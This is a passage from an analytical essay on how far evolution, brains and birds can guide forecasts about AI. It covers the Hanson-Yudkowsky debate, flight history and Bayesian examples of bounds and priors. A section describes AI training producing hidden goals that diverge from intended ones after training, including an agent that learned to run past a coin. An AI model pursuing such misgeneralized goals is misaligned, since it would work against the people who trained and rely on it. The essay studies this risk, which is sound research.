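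Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this overlooks what natural selection favoured. Chimpanzees were not under strong selection for inventing and sharing technology, so they never came close to the best their kind of brain could do. AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, and they would probably notice and build on a weak version of a valuable ability. In his view, progress looks sudden when the goal changes, and developers have kept aiming for usefulness.

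Patel reported a related idea from the writer Gwern and from Shulman. Birds may have a brain design that could grow, but a heavier brain makes it harder to fly. Early humans had hands that could put extra intelligence to use, and they could get more energy from their food by preparing it.

I find Christiano's reply convincing for abilities that developers already measure, but less so for abilities that they don't measure or that have no value until several parts work together. Accumulating knowledge across many copies could be one such ability.

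### Do goals follow what training selects for?

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, and biologists call success at this "genetic fitness". Yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that selection made people care about things like friendship, love and children, which used to go along with fitness, rather than about fitness itself. They warn that training an AI to do what people want might similarly leave it with other goals that match what people want during training but not later.

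*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that fitness depends on passing on traits, not on making copies of a molecule, and that many people do want there to be future people like themselves. A commenter on the post replied that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, so whether this counts as success is a matter of interpretation.

A stronger objection is that selection can alter a brain's goals only through the genome, while gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. For people to care about an abstract idea, the genome would have to produce that concern in every environment they might grow up in. Selection's failure to produce a particular goal is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent will fail too.

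Pope adds that each person today learns afresh from new experiences and rewards, and is not an ancient human trained in one environment and then moved to another. He thinks the way people acquire values during their lives is a better guide to AI. Those values are usually closely related to what a person has found rewarding, which suggests developers can influence a machine's goals by choosing its rewards and experiences.

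The lifetime comparison still gives some reason for concern, because a machine could learn to value something that merely accompanied its reward. Most people, for example, would refuse a drug that gave them endless pleasure if taking it meant abandoning their children. They have come to value the children rather than the reward signal in their brains.

Training has already given a simple program the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to go to the end instead of to the coin. The experiment involved no genome or succession of generations, so the argument that training can produce the wrong goal doesn't need the comparison with evolution.

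The choice of comparison affects how large a mismatch we should expect between a machine's goals and the reward it was trained on. People's goals are far from maximizing fitness but much closer to what they have found rewarding. Experiments on trained models are a better way to find out which pattern machines follow, because researchers can change the reward and train the same network again.

### Observations that would separate the mappings

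One test is to keep a model's weights fixed and have it work in an unfamiliar field for months, building only on its own notes. If it kept improving, as a new employee does, it would meet Byrnes's condition that the inner algorithm works alone. If it stopped improving until developers trained it again, training would look more like lifetime learning.

Karpathy's version of the comparison between pre-training and evolution would gain support if researchers could remove most of a model's factual knowledge without making it slower to learn new things. Pre-training would then have produced a general learner, as evolution did. The comparison would be much weaker if the model lost its ability to learn along with the facts.

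To test for sudden jumps, researchers could compare many copies of a model that share what they learn with copies that start afresh each time, using the same total computing power. A small, steady advantage from sharing would support Pope's view that machines have little wasted learning to recover. If the advantage grew sharply once the models passed a certain level of ability, the human example would deserve more weight.

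To study goals, researchers could train models of different sizes with the same reward but vary the situations in which the models earn it. If training is like one lifetime, the models' choices in new situations should follow those differences in experience. If larger models instead converged on goals that had little to do with either the reward or their experience, they would be more like humans, whose goals often diverge from genetic fitness.

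## How much weight should an argument from biology carry?

Predictions about how machines will learn are arguments by analogy when they are based on how brains evolved or how children grow up. People who argue this way list ways in which a new system resembles a familiar one, then conclude that the two will be alike in one more way. Philosophers have tried to say when this is reasonable. In the nineteenth century, people used birds to make predictions about flying machines, and these predictions provide a test because we know how they turned out.

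### Why resemblance isn't enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785. Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the Sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too.

John Maynard Keynes called the properties that two systems share the **positive analogy** and their known differences the **negative analogy**. The **neutral analogy** consists of the properties of the familiar system that the new one may or may not have, including the one we want to predict. The philosopher Mary Hesse added in 1966 that we also have to look at how the properties within each system depend on one another.

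Counting similarities and differences is not a sound way to judge an analogy, because many are irrelevant and some similarities count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so Mars was more likely to support life then.

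Hesse required a causal link between the shared properties and the predicted one. She also ruled out analogies in which the new system lacks something essential to that link. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, the total amount of which stays constant. By Hesse's standard, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that the amount of heat can change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers her causal condition too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with the electricity in his laboratory. He knew of no cause connecting those twelve properties to the thirteenth, but they had always occurred together.

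In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed two more flexible conditions for a good analogy. First, the shared properties must be clearly connected to the predicted one in the familiar system, whether by a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new system, with no known difference that would break it. John Norton doubts that any general rule can identify good analogies and thinks each one depends on particular facts about the systems. On either view, a forecaster has to find out what made brains intelligent and whether machines have it too, which a list of resemblances can't show.

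### What birds showed about aircraft

Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly. It is fairly safe to infer that a machine could fly too, because the same air and gravity act on both. The inference could mislead an inventor only if the planned machine differed from a bird in some important way.

In 1888, the geologist Joseph Le Conte used biology to argue in *Popular Science* that a true flying machine was impossible. He claimed that no animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and that nature had reached its limit there. He believed that animals' bodies work better than any machine people could hope to build, so the same limit should apply to machines. By his estimate, a flying machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least 300 pounds.

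The Wright brothers' first powered aircraft flew 15 years later, weighing about 750 pounds with its pilot. Le Conte had assumed that engines could not do what muscles had not done. He was probably wrong about animals as well, since most weight estimates for the largest pterosaurs are above 400 pounds.

Two earlier writers had used birds to set minimum requirements for flying machines. *Flying*, a reader's 1853 letter in *Scientific American*, claimed that a machine with less power for its weight than a bird "must inevitably fail". *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, published in the same magazine in 1869, concluded that people would not fly until they found a material as strong, stiff and light as a goose quill.

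Neither requirement follows from the fact that birds fly. A bird shows that its muscles and feathers are sufficient for flight, not that they are necessary. In level flight,

power / weight = speed / (lift / drag)

so an aircraft with large, slow wings needs little power. In 1979, the *Gossamer Albatross* crossed the English Channel with a man pedalling to turn its propeller. He produced about a third of a horsepower for a total weight of more than 200 pounds, less for its weight than a pigeon needs to fly. The Wrights built their wings from wood and cotton cloth, which people already had in 1869, and the wings didn't flap.

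The Wright Flyer was also far less efficient than a bird. The research group AI Impacts (2020) compared how far animals and machines carry each kilogram of their weight per joule of energy. The Wright Flyer averaged 0.042, about a fiftieth of the wandering albatross's 2.2.

An earlier version of the comparison, AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, put evolution slightly ahead of engineers. The later version reverses this because it includes the Zephyr S, a solar aircraft with a score of 112. But AI Impacts left out the energy the Zephyr gains from sunlight. Without it, the aircraft would need about 1,100 times as much lift as drag to reach that score, while the best gliders reach about 70 times.

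#### Could birds have predicted the date?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that one comparison with birds would have predicted roughly when people would fly. His data show that engines reached the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle around the time of the Wrights' first flight. He concludes that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew, and that who succeeded depended on insight and experiment. By analogy, human-level AI might arrive within a few years of computers being able to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. He considers this weak evidence and wants to know whether other inventions followed the same pattern.

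Two engines suggest that his account is incomplete. The 1869 article describes a steam engine by John Stringfellow that produced just over one horsepower and weighed 13 pounds with its boiler, or about 12 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Stringfellow's figure leaves out water and fuel, and the power was calculated rather than measured, so his engine may have been worse than the figure suggests. But Samuel Langley's 1903 engine produced about four times as much power per pound as the Wrights', and his aircraft still crashed, nine days before theirs flew. The wings and controls mattered as well as engine power.

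#### Possibility, bounds and point estimates

The claims people draw from brains vary in strength, just as the claims they drew from birds did. The table shows what can go wrong with each.

| Claim | From birds | From brains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Something heavier than air can fly | A physical system can have human-level intelligence | The planned machine differs from the example in an important way |
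| Upper bound on what is needed | A bird's power is enough for a craft with wings as good as a bird's | Evolution's computation is enough to find an intelligent design | The example had help or luck that nobody counted |
| Lower bound on what is needed | A craft needs at least a bird's power for its weight | A machine needs at least as much computation as a brain | Another design needs less |
| Point estimate | People will fly when engines match muscle | Human-level AI will arrive when training matches a lifetime of computation | The machine uses the resource much better or worse than the organism |

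A single working example can support the first two claims. A lower bound requires showing that no other design could work with less, and a point estimate requires evidence in both directions.

### Does the brain's complexity show that AI is far off?

Kokotajlo also criticizes a common argument that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. These facts are evidence for that conclusion only if they are more likely when AI is hard to build than when it is easy.

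He thinks they are about equally likely in both cases. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of the brain could do everything a brain does. There would still have been selection pressure toward a smaller, more complicated brain, because a brain ten times as large would use more energy, make birth harder, and lengthen childhood, giving an animal more opportunities to die before it reproduced. Evolution was also already acting on huge numbers of animals, so it could find useful instincts and shortcuts with little extra search.

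This probably goes slightly too far. If simple networks worked very well even at the brain's actual size, evolution would have had less reason to complicate them. The brain's complexity is therefore some evidence that simple networks don't work very well at that size, though it isn't evidence against simple networks that need to be larger to work well.

Kokotajlo accepts arguments that name a particular property of the brain, then show that AI needs it and that engineers won't reproduce it soon. His example is learning from little data. An AI without this ability might take so long to learn to run a company that its skills would be out of date by the time it finished. He finds this argument reasonable but isn't convinced, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about the energy efficiency of birds.

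### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogy

In November 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Hanson compared such an AI with the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to use computers to build better tools, and those tools to build still better ones. In 1968, the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team never became dominant. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds should be different.

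In 2008, Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare the mouse to a self-improving AI. That same month, in *Failure by Analogy*, he suggested asking how surprised we could reasonably be if a prediction failed. We could reasonably be shocked if Mercury left the orbit that physics predicts, but not if house prices fell after rising for 20 years. He argued that predictions based on resemblance are usually like the one about house prices. An aircraft flies because its wings push air downwards, and it would fly just as well if birds had never existed.

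Hanson replied that every comparison uses an abstraction, which ignores some details and keeps others. A hammer's length and head mass determine how hard it hits, while its colour and texture determine whether it would look good on a wall. Whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the question. For AI, he preferred abstractions from research on innovation and economic growth, which group the arrival of humans, farming and industry together as times when growth suddenly sped up.

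In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky asked what justified grouping AI with farming and industry. He thought doing so came close to assuming the conclusion. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested his abstractions over decades on systems that grow by accumulating knowledge.

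Hanson's argument does well on Bartha's first condition, because the connection he draws from accumulated knowledge to the speed of growth can be checked against past cases. Yudkowsky's objection, that this connection may change once the system doing the research can redesign itself, concerns the second condition. Nobody could test this in 2008, when machines did hardly any research.

Yudkowsky's own method has limits too. He said he might not have foreseen birds or humans from watching the first self-copying molecule, even if he had understood how it worked. *Failure by Analogy* shows that a weak analogy can have a true conclusion. Yudkowsky wrote that artificial neural networks resemble brains about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, so the resemblance was no reason to expect much from them. He had a point about the resemblance, but neural networks turned out to work extremely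 well.

### How far should a bound move belief?

Suppose a forecaster knows only that training a human-level AI will take between 10^25 and 10^55 FLOP (these limits are invented). She gives each of the 30 orders of magnitude the same probability, about 3.3%. The 16 orders between 10^25 and 10^41 then total 16/30, or 53%.

She then hears an argument that 10^41 FLOP would be enough, as in Cotra's evolution anchor. If she gives the argument a probability t of being sound, and returns to her original beliefs if it isn't, her new probability that the answer lies below 10^41 is

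t + (1 − t) × 16/30

| Trust in the argument | Probability below 10^41 | Probability of each order of magnitude below 10^41 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 3.3% | 10^40 |
| 50% | 77% | 4.8% | About 10^35 |
| 80% | 91% | 5.7% | About 10^34 |
| 100% | 100% | 6.3% | 10^33 |

At 80% trust, the bound lowers her probability of a total above 10^41 from 47% to 9%. But it doesn't help her locate the answer within the 16 orders of magnitude below 10^41. She still considers a total between 10^25 and 10^26 exactly as likely as one between 10^40 and 10^41.

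The medians depend on the range Cotra started with. If she had started at 10^30 instead of 10^25, 80% trust in the same bound would have given a median of about 10^36. The starting range matters a great deal for dates, because effective compute would take about 16 years to grow by 16 orders of magnitude at its recent rate, and about 29 years at the rate she assumed.

Failed attempts should also affect her trust in the bound. Suppose that engineers train machines with up to 10^29 FLOP and none reaches human level. This had a probability of 12/16 if the bound is sound and 26/30 if she has to go back to her original beliefs. Her trust therefore falls from 80% to

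(0.8 × 12/16) / (0.8 × 12/16 + 0.2 × 26/30) = 78%

Early failures are very weak evidence against a bound this high. If machines were still failing at 10^40 FLOP, her trust would have fallen to 33%.

### Several estimates with one assumption

Several analogies with the same conclusion are stronger than a single analogy only if they could be wrong for different reasons.

Suppose that six biological estimates of training compute each contain two errors. One is specific to that estimate, such as a wrong count of synapses. The other is common to all six, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently machines use computation compared with brains. If each error has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of

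√(3² + 3²/n)

A single estimate has a standard deviation of 4.2 orders of magnitude, and the average of six has a standard deviation of 3.2. Averaging even a thousand estimates would not bring it below three, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. If the six estimates were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of only 1.7.

A forecaster can also treat the estimates as rival answers and divide her probability among them, as Cotra did with her anchors. This keeps their disagreement visible, but an error they share would still shift them all in the same direction. A less precise estimate that doesn't depend on brains can therefore be more useful than a seventh biological one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar practice in archaeology, where researchers combine moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence.

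### When should measurements replace the analogy?

In 1901, the Wrights built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of small model wings of many different shapes, so they didn't have to rely on birds for this information. An inventor with such measurements has little reason to ask how much lift a buzzard's wing produces.

AI researchers can similarly train small models and extrapolate to larger ones. How much weight the results deserve depends on how far the extrapolation has to reach. If two independent estimates have standard deviations a and b, the usual way to combine them gives the first a weight of

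(1/a²) / (1/a² + 1/b²)

Suppose an analogy with the brain suggests 10^35 FLOP, give or take four orders of magnitude, while tests on machines suggest 10^30, give or take one. The analogy gets a weight of 1/17, or 6%, and the combined estimate is about 10^30.3. If the tests were also uncertain by four orders of magnitude, the two estimates would get equal weight and the result would be 10^32.5.

Measurements should therefore replace arguments from biology when researchers have tested the quantity they care about on similar machines, near the scale in question. Training costs for existing models meet this standard. Predictions about abilities no machine has yet shown don't meet it, because researchers have to guess how current test scores relate to those abilities. The brain can still be useful evidence for such predictions, but it should count for less as better tests appear.

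### How strong should a borrowed prior be?

A designer who copies an assumption from an animal is also relying on an analogy, so the strength of the assumption should depend on how well it is likely to fit the machine's task. A simple Bayesian learner illustrates this.

A robot has to estimate how often its grip succeeds. The true rate is 50%, but the robot doesn't know this. Its designer gives it a starting guess and has it treat the guess as if it came from k earlier trials. After n real trials, it estimates the rate as

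(k × guess + number of successes) / (k + n)

A large k makes a strong prior, and k = 0 means no starting guess. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points. Each of the two adjustable guesses counts as much as 100 trials. In the last column, the robot never changes its guess.

| Real trials | No starting guess | Guess of 52%, adjustable | Guess of 70%, adjustable | Guess of 52%, fixed |
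|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With ten trials, the good guess cuts the error to about a seventh. The poor guess makes the robot worse than one with no guess, and after 100 trials its error is twice as large. Enough data corrects both adjustable guesses.

A fixed guess becomes a greater disadvantage as data accumulate, even if it is nearly right. The guess of 52% helps the robot until about 625 trials. After 10,000, the robot's error is four times as large as it would be without a guess, and after a million it is 40 times as large.

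If the designer knows how far off the guess is likely to be, the best strength is

k = variance of one trial / (error of the guess)²

One trial here has a variance of 0.25, so a guess that is off by two percentage points should count as 0.25/0.02², or 625 trials, while one that is off by 20 points should count as only about six. The best strength is the same however many real trials the robot will have, but the guess helps less as trials accumulate. At its best strength, the guess that is off by two points reduces the error after ten trials from 15.8 points to about 2. After 10,000 trials, it reduces the error by only 3%.

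A well-chosen prior is most useful to a learner with few trials, such as a newborn animal or a robot that learns in the real world.
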